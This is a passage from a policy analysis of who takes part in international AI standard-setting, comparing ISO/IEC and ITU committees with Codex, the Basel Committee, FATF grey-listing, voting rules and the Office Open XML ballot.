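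A sample chosen this way is good for finding problems that people in different positions have noticed, but it can't show how common each problem is. The interviewees' impressions of who speaks and who abstains are also not a count of votes. The focus on fairness matters too, because fairness attracts civil society groups and governments with discrimination laws to defend. A standard on testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon would probably attract fewer participants, and the gap between countries with and without the relevant expertise might be wider.

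Although one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had ever been involved in, the interviewees said that civil society organisations, smaller companies and people from the Global South lacked the time and money to take a full part. Delegations from the Global South often abstained. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the procedure. If that is right, a country that replaces its delegate every two years gets less than six months of confident work from each one, and a one-year travel grant ends before its holder reaches that point.

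Membership has grown from the 22 participating members in an early presentation by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 to the 45 that Roberts and Ziosi found. The parent committee for information technology gives a rough idea of the regional balance. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 participating members for its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo. The table sorts them by region and by the World Bank's income groups at the time.

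| Region | Participating members listed | High-income | Middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, including Russia | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Asia-Pacific | 6 | 4 | 2 (China, India) | 0 |
| Americas | 3 | 2 | 1 (Brazil) | 0 |
| Africa | 2 | 0 | 2 (Nigeria, South Africa) | 0 |
| Middle East | 1 | 1 (Saudi Arabia) | 0 | 0 |

SC 42 has more members than this and may well be more varied, but its leadership looks much the same. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists 17 leadership posts in SC 42 and its working groups. People from rich countries held 15 of them, and the other two holders came from China and South Africa. The South African represented ISO's language committee, which runs a joint group with SC 42. These posts matter because the holders run the meetings, and the committee's leaders decide when an objection is serious enough to hold up a draft.

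### Firms with experts in several countries

The contrast between rich and poor countries partly reflects which of them host large technology companies. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, observe that most participation in standards work comes from multinationals that can keep teams of experienced experts, while charities, small firms and academics struggle to keep up. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that some people, generously paid by Big Tech, spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five.

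ISO and IEC give each country one vote, but a multinational can also place an employee on the national committee of each country where it has an office. Suppose a company does this in ten countries, and in each its employee is the only committee member with time to study a draft on model testing. Each employee suggests the same comment, the other members have no strong view, and the committee adopts it. SC 42 then receives a comment written in one office as the position of ten countries. This breaks no rule, and other countries may mistake the ten matching comments for broad international agreement.

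Several interviewees described companies placing representatives on national committees in this way, but they did not establish how often it changes a standard. Membership lists do show that foreign-owned companies can join. The American mirror committee for SC 42 includes Nokia of America and Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, according to INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, and both have foreign parent companies. There are good reasons to admit them, since they do business in the United States and know the technology. A national committee with few experts may also welcome anyone who can explain a draft.

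Several of the leading AI developers have so far stayed away from the committees, partly because they have no tradition of taking part. That would probably change if an international standard began to decide which models a company could sell. The developers could afford to send experts to every national committee that would accept them, and a country with one part-time official would then find it much harder to check their proposals.

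### China's part in the ITU

Governments can organise in a similar way, and China has done so in the ITU. In March 2025 the ITU approved recommendation F.748.44, a voluntary standard for benchmarking foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) records that it went through the alternative approval process, a quicker route for technical texts. Its backers call it the first international standard of its kind. By July 2026 they were turning it into a testing system they described as global public infrastructure, with the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leading the effort. A new ITU group on embodied AI, which covers robots and other machines that act in the physical world, also had Chinese leaders and planned to meet next in Hangzhou.

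Critics can fairly call this capture. Stokel-Walker argues that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe, capable and trustworthy. The people who write a benchmark choose its tasks, languages and scoring, and each choice can favour the models they know best. A test with half its questions in Chinese would suit Chinese developers, much as a test entirely in English suits American ones. A government that adopted the benchmark instead of writing its own would adopt those choices too.

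Arnaud Taddei of the American chip and software company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's study group on cybersecurity standards, complained instead that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. The Chinese, he said, "have planned it, they have organized themselves". On this view, China has done the work that others chose not to do. Other countries can organise too when they want to. A second new ITU group, on verifying the identity of AI agents, is backed by Huawei and China Mobile but also by the French company Thales and the governments of France and South Korea.

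Taddei's reply is a convincing answer to the United States and Europe, which have plenty of experts and sent few of them, but not to a country that has nobody to send. For Sierra Leone, for example, a benchmark written by Chinese engineers has the same drawback as one written by American engineers, because no one from Sierra Leone helped choose the questions in either.

The stakes have been fairly modest so far. ITU says its foundation model standards measure qualities such as functionality, accuracy and reliability, to help industry test and choose products. A later addition, F.748.77, sets out a general framework for assessing these models, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* (2026). Neither recommendation covers whether a model is too dangerous to release. But when someone proposes a dangerous-capability test, a group that has run the general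 tests for several years will already have the staff and be used to working together, and the other members will have to catch up.

### Paying people to attend

The most direct remedy is money. The UN's food and health agencies run the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards and has paid for delegates from poorer countries on a large scale. Just Food reported the launch of the commission's first trust fund, a US$40 million plan to help 120 developing countries over 12 years. That is about $28,000 a year for each country, enough for some flights and hotels but not for a team.

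The fund did get people to meetings. Between 2004 and 2015 it supported over 2,300 participants and trained over 1,200 people, according to Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*. That averages fewer than two supported participants a year for each of 120 countries. But a delegate who arrives without a national position, or without laboratory data to support one, can do little except listen. The agencies seem to have reached a similar conclusion.

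The successor fund, which began in 2016, aimed to make participation more effective and build lasting capacity inside each country. It started 43 projects involving 62 countries, and Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund* credits it with more proposals for new work and more national positions from low- and middle-income members. This is the fund's own account and doesn't compare these members with similar countries that received no help, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

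Donors also influence who gets the money. An early report by the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *FAO/WHO Trust Fund for Participation of Developing Countries in Codex Standard-Setting Procedures* describes rewriting the eligibility rules to balance the conflicting wishes of donors and recipients. This problem would be worse for an AI fund if its donors were the companies whose models the standards covered. Funding it from members' dues would be safer but would make membership more expensive for everyone else.

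Food is also an easier subject for such a fund. Many poor countries export food and already employ inspectors and chemists, but few have anyone who evaluates frontier models. A person who learns to do so can earn far more at an AI company. An AI fund would probably have to pay salaries for several years as well as airfares. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, focused and continued grants, which would fit this need, but they found few existing examples.

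### Cheaper kinds of help

Meeting online saves members the airfare. SC 42 held six consecutive plenary meetings online between April 2020 and late 2022, then met in Berlin in April 2023 with the option of joining remotely. Membership grew over these years, but Roberts and Ziosi were still told in interviews that Global South members participated less. Online meetings need as much preparation as in-person ones and can take longer. Each of the online plenaries ran for ten days or more, compared with five days for the one in Berlin.

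Training is also cheap. When SC 42 met in Singapore in April 2026, over 250 experts from more than 35 national bodies attended, and the hosts ran workshops for South-East Asian governments and for national standards bodies. According to IDM, the workshops for standards bodies covered how to apply ISO and IEC standards in governance. This is useful, but it prepares people to use standards that others wrote. ISO and IEC also offer courses on drafting, but Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees rarely mentioned them as a good way to learn the procedure. The ITU's long-running programme, Bridging the Standardization Gap, trains delegates from developing countries and helps some of them attend meetings, but the best-organised delegation has still taken the lead on AI evaluation.

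Twinning, in which an experienced national body works alongside a newer one, gives people practice in the job. SC 42's joint group with the language committee has a similar arrangement, with one convenor from France and one from South Africa. The risk is that the junior partner adopts the senior partner's views along with its knowledge of the procedure.

Neighbouring countries could also share experts. One country may not vote on behalf of another, but an outside organisation with the right kind of liaison status can see a committee's documents and nominate experts to its working groups. In June 2026 ISO listed 25 such organisations for SC 42, including the European Commission and the European Trade Union Confederation, but no regional body from Africa, Asia or Latin America. If a regional body gained this status, three or four good experts could follow the drafting for a dozen countries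 and advise each on how to vote. The body would have no vote, and two-thirds of the participating members that voted would have to approve its application.

### How to tell whether participation is real

A long list of members is weak evidence of participation, since a country can keep its membership by abstaining. Attendance is only slightly better evidence. More informative evidence would be how many technical comments each country submitted, how many of those changed the text, who edited the drafts, who proposed new projects, and how often a country voted for or against a text instead of abstaining.

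Committees already record some of this. After an enquiry ballot, the secretariat sends national bodies a report with the votes, the comments and its response to each comment. A new AI body could publish these figures by country every year at little cost. A few older records show what they might reveal. In October 2020 SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 projects. British experts edited four, French and German experts two each, and Chinese, Indian and Japanese experts one each. The Indian editor was responsible for a standard on managing big data analytics, and had far more say over its text than a vote would have given India.

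A delegation can inflate its comment count by submitting forty punctuation corrections. A country can also get credit for work that a company did. Publishing each expert's employer and the number of comments that changed a requirement would solve much of both problems.

Not every country should try to take part in everything. Singapore is rich and well organised, yet IMDA's *Participation in international standardisation* lists it as a participating member of only 11 committees in information technology and finance. A poorer country with two experts might reasonably abstain on most of SC 42's projects and put all its effort into one, such as a test of how safely models behave in its own languages. Its voting record would look weak, but it could have more influence than a country that votes yes on every draft without reading it.

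## Giving a voice to states outside a small body

Travel grants and training help countries that already have a seat, but not those the founders never invited. A small founding group may work faster, but people in other countries will use the same models, suffer from the same accidents and perhaps live under the same rules.

States outside a small body can sometimes refuse its rules. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) note in *Global AI governance* that states with no part in drafting earlier Council of Europe conventions have refused to ratify them and have pressed for a more representative UN process instead. In banking, by contrast, more than a hundred countries said they followed a standard that twelve had written. Much of the difference was that refusing the banking standard would have done a country more harm.

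### Being affected and being in control

There are two main principles for deciding who should have a say. One is that everyone affected by a decision should help make it. The other is that the decision belongs to the states that can create or control the risk, since only they can carry it out.

In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke argues for giving affected countries a voice. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, and he describes AI as "developed by a few but deployed to many". One of his examples is cancer-detection software that misdiagnoses patients in the Global South because its developers trained it on data from rich countries, where darker skin and some patterns of disease are rarer. A health ministry in one of the affected countries would probably notice the errors sooner than the developer, so these countries have useful knowledge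 to offer as well as a fair claim to be heard.

Applied literally, though, this principle would admit every state. A model that helps someone spread a disease endangers people in all 193 UN member states, and a body that seated them all would no longer be small. The principle also doesn't specify how large a say each state should get. A wave of automated cyberattacks would do more harm in a country whose banks and hospitals run online than in one that still relies on cash and paper. A strict rule on releasing models also affects people, and it would burden the developers' home countries most.

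The case for leaving decisions to a small body of states is mainly practical. Roberts and colleagues observe that so few places can develop and regulate AI that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to deal with the key risks, leaving aside whether others would find it legitimate. But these places also gain most from the release of a new model. Suppose a model would bring the developers' home countries 10 units of benefit and 2 of expected harm from accidents, and bring everyone else 3 units of benefit and 15 of expected harm. The home countries would approve the model because they gain 8 units overall, although the world as a whole loses 4. A vote of all the affected states would stop the release, but only if the home countries complied with the result.

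The numbers are invented, but they show why neither principle is enough alone. The affected states have good reason to want caution but can't enforce it, and the states in control have too little reason to use their power to do so. A sensible division is to choose who writes the test methods by capability, since a method needs people who can run it, and outsiders can check the results. Capability should not determine who decides how much risk is acceptable, because knowing how to build a model gives a country no special right to decide what dangers other people should accept.

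### How twelve countries wrote a rule for a hundred

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision started with states in control. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of rich countries that came to have eleven members, founded it at the end of 1974 after the German bank Herstatt failed. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that the committee has no authority over any government and that its conclusions have no legal force.

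Its best-known early rule, the capital accord of 1988, required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital means shareholders' money and similar funds that can absorb losses. A bank needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan in the riskiest class, and $1.6 million for a loan of the same size with a risk weight of 20%.

The United States and Britain did much of the early work. They had introduced capital rules at home and worried that banks from other rich countries would benefit from laxer rules. They agreed on a common approach in 1987, and according to *The Basel Committee and Global Governance* (Alexander, 2003), their agreement became the basis of the committee's draft. The committee published the draft that December, took comments for six months and issued the final text in July 1988. Its members at the time were Belgium,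 Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

A seat on the Basel Committee was valuable because members made room in the capital accord for the peculiarities of one another's banking systems. The accord, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), gives examples of the funds that may count as capital, including long-term preferred shares in Canada, *titres participatifs* in France, *Genussscheine* in Germany and mandatory convertible debt in the United States. Other countries' banking systems had peculiarities too, but those countries had no representative on the committee to raise them. The committee sent its draft to supervisors around the world, but it organised consultations only in the G10 countries.

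It also sent out the final text and encouraged other countries to apply it to banks with significant international business. Powell (2002), in *A Capital Accord for Emerging Economies?*, reported that more than 100 countries claimed to adhere to it.

No treaty obliged countries outside the Basel Committee to adopt its rules. But under principles the committee had adopted in 1983, a country could refuse entry to a foreign bank if it thought the home government supervised the bank badly. A small country whose banks wanted branches in London or New York therefore had good reason to adopt rules that British and American supervisors would recognise. Jones and Zeitz (2019), in *Regulatory convergence in the financial periphery*, also trace the spread of the rules to such ties between countries. Elsewhere they add that a ready-made rule saves a regulator the expense of designing one and gives it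 some protection from blame in a crisis. The World Bank and the IMF encouraged adoption too.

Jones, in *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, uses eleven case studies from Africa, Asia and Latin America to show how governments and banks also used the standards to reassure foreign investors and regulators. She notes that three days after economic sanctions on Iran were lifted in January 2016, its central bank governor promised to adopt the latest standards.

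Non-members kept some freedom, however, because they can choose which parts of the standards to adopt. Members promise to apply the standards in full to their international banks, and they have reviewed one another's rules since 2012. The Global Economic Governance Programme's *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption* covers 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries in 2015. Nineteen had adopted none of the 22 components in the newer, more complicated standards, 21 had adopted between one and nine, and five had adopted ten or more. Their selectiveness seems reasonable, since members had designed the rules for banks with trillions of dollars in assets.

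### Why the committee let others in

Alexander told a meeting of developing countries in 2003 that the Basel Committee's closed deliberations made its rules less effective as well as less legitimate. Supervisors from non-member countries did help write a 1996 report on cross-border banking, which 140 countries endorsed, and the committee says they played a vital part in its Core Principles a year later. But those were general principles of good supervision, and the members still decided how much capital a bank must hold.

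The financial crisis of 2008 led the Basel Committee to expand its membership. The crisis had begun among banks that the existing members supervised, which probably weakened their claim to write rules for everyone. The leaders of the G20, which includes large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, then called on the main standard-setting bodies to review their membership. The Basel Committee (2009) cited this call when it announced an enlargement in March 2009. In June, it invited the remaining G20 countries (Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Türkiye) along with Hong Kong and Singapore (Basel Committee, 2009).

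The committee now has members from 28 jurisdictions. Jones argues that the newcomers have been less active than the older members, who have more staff and expertise, and that the poorest countries remain outside. The enlargement therefore applied the principle of control to a changed world economy. Countries were admitted because their economies had grown too large to leave out, not because the old rules had suited them badly, and even they had to wait until 21 years after the first accord.

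### The Financial Action Task Force and its lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, puts much more direct pressure on outsiders. Its founders were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. It has admitted more members since, but most countries take part through regional bodies modelled on it, such as those for the Caribbean and for Asia and the Pacific. These bodies evaluate their own members against the FATF's rules and help them improve. The FATF's plenary meeting decides which countries go on its public lists.

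*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how the FATF evaluates a country. The FATF's secretariat sets a timetable with the country at least six months before an evaluation visit. A team of about five experts in law, finance and law enforcement then spends around ten working days there. The plenary discusses the team's report at least 27 weeks later, and in the meantime the country can comment and meet the team to dispute its ratings. But the plenary decides the report's final wording.

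A country with serious weaknesses that promises to work on them goes on the "grey list". One that refuses to cooperate, or makes too little progress, can go on the blacklist, and the FATF then asks other countries to take measures against it. The FATF updates both lists every February, June and October. In February 2021 the grey list contained 19 countries and territories, including Ghana, Jamaica, Pakistan and Senegal, but none of the FATF's founders. The burden of enforcement therefore fell on countries that hadn't founded the organization. This needn't mean that the FATF was biased, since rich countries can afford better financial regulators.

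A grey listing puts pressure on a country through private banks, though the listing itself forbids nothing. Many banks use automated systems to rate each country's risk, and update those systems when the FATF publishes its list. A new listing can lead banks to add checks on payments, lower lending limits, or close the accounts that the country's own banks use to do business abroad.

### What grey-listing costs

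The cost is hard to measure because countries go on the list for a reason, and the same weak institutions may put investors off anyway. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, tried to separate the two. They collected quarterly data on 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Gaps in the data left 81 for the main estimate, 28 of which had been on the grey list. In simplified form, their model was:

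*inflow = α × listed + controls + country effect + error*

*Inflow* is the foreign capital entering a country as a percentage of its quarterly GDP. *Listed* is 1 in the three quarters either side of a listing and 0 otherwise, so α is the effect of the listing. The controls cover everything else that moves capital, such as American interest rates or a country's credit rating. Counting combinations and changes over time, there were 2,842 possible controls, far too many to include.

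Kida and Paetzold chose among them with lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and so reduces the unhelpful ones to zero. They ran it once to find the variables that predicted capital inflows and again to find those that predicted grey-listing, then put all the variables selected in either run into an ordinary regression. The second run guards against leaving out a variable that looks unimportant for inflows but is closely tied to listing. If such a variable were left out, its effect on inflows would look like an effect of listing.

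They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 10.5%. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, this is $760 million less in a typical quarter around the listing. The drop affected foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank loans and other credit. The estimate depends a good deal on how many quarters are counted. It was 4.8% with one quarter on either side of the listing and 8.2% with four. Listings also made up less than 1% of their observations, and several earlier studies had found small effects or none.

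Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been listed, and found a much smaller fall in inflows, between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also tested for a sudden change when the FATF published its decision and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which is some evidence that the listing itself was responsible. Countries that left the list recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss. The smaller figure deserves more weight because it rests on more listings and on two methods that roughly agree, although it isn't meant to capture all the harm done when investors learn of a country's weaknesses during the evaluation.

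Neither study measured whether listing reduces money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui relay an argument by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance, at an economic cost.

Critics add that the listed states are penalized for breaking rules they had no part in writing. Defenders can answer that the rules have spread across most of the world and that the regional bodies brought outsiders in. The spread of the rules is weak evidence of consent when states that refuse them suffer this much. The regional bodies are a better answer, but they mainly help countries meet the rules, while a country that thinks a rule is wrong needs a way to change it.

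### What could carry the pressure in AI

Almost every country needs access to the international payment system, and a fairly small number of large banks provide it. AI has no close equivalent, so a standards body that wanted to put pressure on countries outside it would have to use their need for chips, cloud services, models or markets.

Chips are the strongest candidate. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But a country that rents computing abroad or just uses other people's models may not care about importing advanced chips, and the chips a country already has will keep working. Making imports depend on certification also raises trade and incentive questions that go well beyond representation.

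Cloud companies are more like banks. They have customers in many countries, can cut a customer off quickly, and worry about penalties from their own governments. They might also overreact as banks do. If an AI body lists a country for having no law on reporting incidents, a cloud company that earns little there may find it cheaper to leave than to check each customer. A hospital would then lose its service along with any careless developer. The slow recovery after grey-listing suggests that some of these customers would not get service back soon.

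Withholding access to models puts even less pressure on countries, because a country that a developer blocks from a model on its own servers can switch to a rival or to a model whose files are public. Withholding access to markets puts pressure mostly on developers. Small states could apply that pressure if they bought together, but each has too few customers to have much effect alone.

A more basic problem is that all these forms of pressure would do the most damage to countries that build no dangerous models. Lagarda and Verastegui found that grey-listing reduced inflows mainly in emerging economies and in those more open to trade. That makes some sense for money laundering, since dirty money can move through any country with a bank. But frontier AI comes from a few large economies that also control most of the chips and cloud services. An AI grey list would therefore do very little damage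 to the United States or China, neither of which signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026.

Such a list would still be useful against a country that tried to attract developers with lax rules, because it would need foreign chips to host them. Alexander describes the Basel principles of 1983 as a response to a similar worry, that countries would weaken supervision to attract foreign capital. But this use is narrow, and in most of the world an AI body would have less power to compel governments than the Basel Committee or the FATF had. Its founders therefore have a selfish reason to consult outsiders as well as a moral one, because a government that can ignore a standard with little consequence will want some reason to think of it as its own.

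### Ways to give outsiders a say

The easiest thing to offer outside states is observer status, which lets them read drafts and usually speak, but not vote. This gives governments early warning of new rules and a chance to point out mistakes. It fails when members change nothing in response to comments but cite the observers' presence as a sign of wide support. Richer outside states may also take most of the places. The Basel Committee has long had a consultative group for non-members, but Jones reports that developed countries dominate it and that poorer ones are badly under-represented.

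Shared seats would give more states a voice. In a constituency system, like the one on the IMF's board, several countries elect one representative who speaks and votes for all of them. A body with 20 seats could include 100 states by giving 15 seats to individual members and five to constituencies of 17. But if nine members of a constituency want stricter limits on risk and eight fear losing access to useful models, the representative votes for stricter limits and the record doesn't show that eight disagreed. The largest country in the group may also keep the seat for itself. Taking turns prevents that, but with one-year terms each country would serve only once every 17 years, and a year is hardly long enough to learn the job. Longer terms and a published record of what each country wanted would be better.

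Regional bodies suit AI fairly well, since a dozen small countries could run one good testing centre together but not one each. The FATF's experience suggests that a regional body can end up just checking its neighbours against rules made elsewhere. To avoid this, it would need the right to propose changes to the standard and get a decision on them. It would also need its own money, because a region will find it awkward to oppose the founders if it depends on them for its evaluators.

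A duty to consult is easier to add to a small body because it doesn't change the membership. The founders would have to publish drafts, invite comments from any state and explain in writing why they accepted or rejected each one. The Basel Committee did part of this in 1988 and made some changes as a result, but by then the British and American agreement had already shaped the draft. Roberts and colleagues cite research showing that civil society groups mobilise less against financial rules that are more complex. Asking outsiders before drafting begins what harms worry them would help with both problems, as would a short statement of how each rule would affect countries that have no developers.

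Finally, the founders could let any state join once it met certain conditions. This is fairer than the Basel enlargement, which worked by invitation, so a poor country could not earn a place however well it supervised its banks. An AI body might admit any state that had a law on reporting serious incidents and access to a competent testing institute. A shared regional institute should count, because requiring each state to have its own would keep out most of the countries the condition was supposed to welcome. The founders might also tighten the conditions whenever an unwelcome candidate came close to meeting them. This would be harder if the founding agreement set out the conditions and an independent panel judged whether a state met them.

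New members would still inherit rules that others wrote. The body could automatically reopen some of those rules whenever its membership has grown by, say, a quarter. Developers would reasonably complain if every test method were debated again each time, so it would be better to reopen only the limits on acceptable risk.

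## Choosing how the body decides

The body's members will sometimes disagree, so its founders need a rule for making decisions when they do. A government can accept losing an argument over the format of a test report, but it might ignore a decision it opposed on which models companies may release.

### Four possible rules

Consensus protects each member from rules that it could not accept at home, and governments that have agreed to a rule are more likely to apply it. But consensus favours whatever happens when members fail to agree. In AI, companies would keep releasing models on their own terms, so a state that wanted no limits would only have to keep objecting. The founders could reverse this by agreeing that companies will hold back any model above a certain capability until the members have approved a test for it. States that wanted the model released would then have to seek a compromise,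 which would also make them reluctant to found a body on those terms.

If each state has one vote and a majority decides, no single country can block the rest. But the majority can also approve rules that it has no means of carrying out. Thirty countries without a frontier developer could outvote the two or three that have nearly all the developers, and the losing governments could decline to enforce the rules.

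Weighted voting gives some states more votes than others. At the IMF, votes depend mainly on each member's financial contribution. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block those decisions alone. An AI body that weighted votes by computing power would give the United States at least as much control. The body's rules would be easier to enforce, but they could expose other states to risks they had voted against.

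The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, uses a more balanced rule. Its members can vote to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already controls if two-thirds of them agree, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits bind every member, including those that voted against them. An AI body could require a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of the rest. If only two states had frontier developers, though, a majority of them would mean both, so either could block any decision.

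A panel of experts could decide without waiting for governments to bargain, which would help if a new model turned out to be dangerous. The panel would also protect technical findings from states that dislike them. But voters can't remove its members, and many of the people best qualified to serve work for the developers or used to. The members would also make political choices whenever a finding depended on how cautious to be.

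### How ISO and IEC count votes

ISO and IEC look for consensus while drafting and then put the text to a vote. The 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, which ISO (2026) scheduled to take effect on 5 October, requires at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be against. The count excludes abstentions, as well as votes against that come without technical comments.

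Suppose 21 of SC 42's 45 participating members abstain on a draft and nobody outside the committee votes, which leaves 24 votes. Two-thirds of 24 is 16, but a draft with 16 votes in favour would fail because 8 members would have voted against it, and at most 6, a quarter of those voting, can do so. The draft therefore needs 18 votes in favour, which is 75% of the votes cast but only 40% of the members.

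When only participating members vote, the limit on negative votes is always harder to meet than the two-thirds requirement, so approval takes three-quarters of the votes cast. The more members abstain, the fewer have to vote in favor.

| Members abstaining | Votes cast | Most votes against that still let the draft pass | Fewest votes in favour | Share of all 45 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 11 | 34 | 76% |
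| 9 | 36 | 9 | 27 | 60% |
| 21 | 24 | 6 | 18 | 40% |
| 33 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 20% |

Countries outside the committee can change the result in either direction. The draft that failed by 16 votes to 8 would pass if eight outside countries also voted in favour, because the 8 votes against would be exactly a quarter of the 32 cast. It would then have passed with the support of 36% of the participating members. Outside countries can also defeat a draft that every voting member supports. If 24 members vote in favour, nine outside votes against are enough, because 9 is more than a quarter of the 33 cast.

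A new body could guard against very low turnout by also requiring votes in favour from half of all members, or 23 out of 45. Abstaining would then have the same effect as voting against. This requirement would stop a small group of active countries from writing the rules alone, but it could also hold up good drafts just because many members lacked the experts to judge them. It would make more sense for votes on a limit on acceptable risk, which a government can judge from a good summary, than for votes on the details of a test.

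### Close votes on growth hormones

The Codex Alimentarius Commission prefers consensus when it adopts food standards, but it can decide by a simple majority of the votes cast. Its votes in 1995 and 2012 on drugs that make farm animals grow faster were very close.

*ALINORM 95/37*, the report of the Codex Alimentarius Commission's 1995 session, lists draft residue limits for five growth hormones as ready for adoption. The European Community had banned such hormones in farm animals since 1988. The commission approved the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. That October, a British minister told Parliament that the decision did not bind member countries (Hansard, 1995).

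But the decision had more influence than that suggests, because a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety, in effect since that January, presumes that national rules based on Codex standards are lawful. The United States used the agreement to challenge the European ban. In 1997 a WTO panel's interim report found that the ban had no scientific basis, according to the University of Reading's *Food Law News* (1997). The WTO's appeal judges later agreed that Europe had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment, though they held that countries need not copy Codex standards. Europe kept the ban. From 1999 the United States charged 100% duties on about $117 million of European goods a year, and the two sides did not settle until 2009.

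Ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, caused a similar dispute. In 2011 the United States asked for a vote on the draft limits. The commission first voted 64 to 54 to use a secret ballot, according to *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012), but did not adopt the limits that year. In July 2012 it recognised that it could not reach consensus, voted again and approved the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, as WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* reports. The limits were 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, 40 for liver and 90 for kidney, according to UN News (2012).

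The two sides drew opposite lessons from the vote. HealthforAnimals' *Codex Alimentarius Breaks Deadlock on Veterinary Medicines* (2012), from the industry that makes such drugs, called it a landmark decision. The American delegate's report, published by USDA (2012), said the session's results affirmed the importance of science and established procedure. The EU argued in a statement, reprinted in 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), that "for standards to be universally applicable, they also need to be universally accepted".

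Acceptance was far from universal. China, India and Russia had opposed the limits along with the EU, according to *Ractopamine* (2012), an EU Council paper. The EU and China kept their bans. Some large American meat companies later stopped using ractopamine in their pigs so that they could sell pork to China, so China's ban affected how they raised the animals more than the Codex limit did. But the vote did influence wavering governments. The United States had been pressing Taiwan to admit beef containing traces of the drug, and within weeks of the vote Taiwan adopted the Codex limit for beef.

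The commission has also tried waiting. A draft standard for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that increases milk production, has been at the final step since 1995, according to USDA (2013). After one meeting in Rome, the campaign group Third World Network reported that members had set the draft aside because a vote would have been too narrow. In 2015 members had a third expert assessment but still could not agree, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015). The commission had avoided another narrow victory, but after twenty years it still had no international limit for the hormone.

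These disputes affected acceptance of the standards much more than their technical quality, which changed little because members accepted or rejected figures that independent experts had proposed. Countries also tend to favour voting when they expect to win. The Codex Alimentarius Commission recorded that when it adopted a set of guidelines by 46 votes to 16, the United States, on the losing side this time, objected that members had not had time to study the legal consequences.

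A close vote on an AI standard might cause more trouble than one on a meat standard. A country can refuse imports of meat produced with ractopamine, but it may be unable to stop criminals abroad from using an AI model against it, even if it rejected the threshold that allowed the model's release.

### Office Open XML and the late arrivals

A majority also depends on who has joined by the time of the vote. Microsoft developed the Office Open XML file format for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Ecma International, an industry association, approved it as a standard in 2006 and sent it to ISO and IEC under their fast-track procedure, which let an outside organisation submit a finished text for a vote. National bodies had five months to examine the text of about 6,000 pages. Opponents argued that it was full of errors and duplicated OpenDocument, a format that ISO and IEC had already approved.

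In the months before the ballot closed in September 2007, around ten countries became participating members of the parent committee for information technology, and most of them voted in favour. Critics accused Microsoft of recruiting supporters, though its opponents were campaigning too. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee had offered business partners marketing help if they joined the national committee and voted yes. The Swedish standards body annulled its vote, and the reason it gave was that one participant had voted more than once.

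The draft failed this first ballot, with 53% of participating members' votes in favour and 26% of all votes against. Ecma then proposed about 1,000 responses to the national bodies' comments, and delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to consider them. They had time to discuss only a minority and settled most of the rest in a written vote. Countries could then change their votes, and the draft passed with 75% of participating members' votes in favour and 14% of all votes against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success.

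The changes did correct many errors, but a committee could hardly have checked 6,000 pages properly in that time. Microsoft's own software took years to support the stricter version of the standard. The format is very widely used, though probably more because Microsoft Office is popular than because of the vote. The process also left the subcommittee on document formats with many new members, and some of its ordinary ballots later failed because too few of them voted.

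The ISO and IEC rule is still open to this tactic. Suppose 24 participating members vote 14 to 10 in favour of a draft, and 16 outside countries all vote yes. Only 10 of the 40 votes are against, which is exactly a quarter, but the draft fails because just 58% of the participating members voted for it. If ten of the outside countries join the committee before the ballot, the participating members vote 24 to 10, or 71% in favour, and the draft passes even though no country has changed its vote.

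ISO/IEC still let a national body join a committee at any time. A new AI body could require new members to wait six months before their votes count towards the two-thirds majority. That would make it harder for a company to recruit supporters for a single ballot, but honest newcomers would have to wait too. New members could still comment and send experts while they waited.

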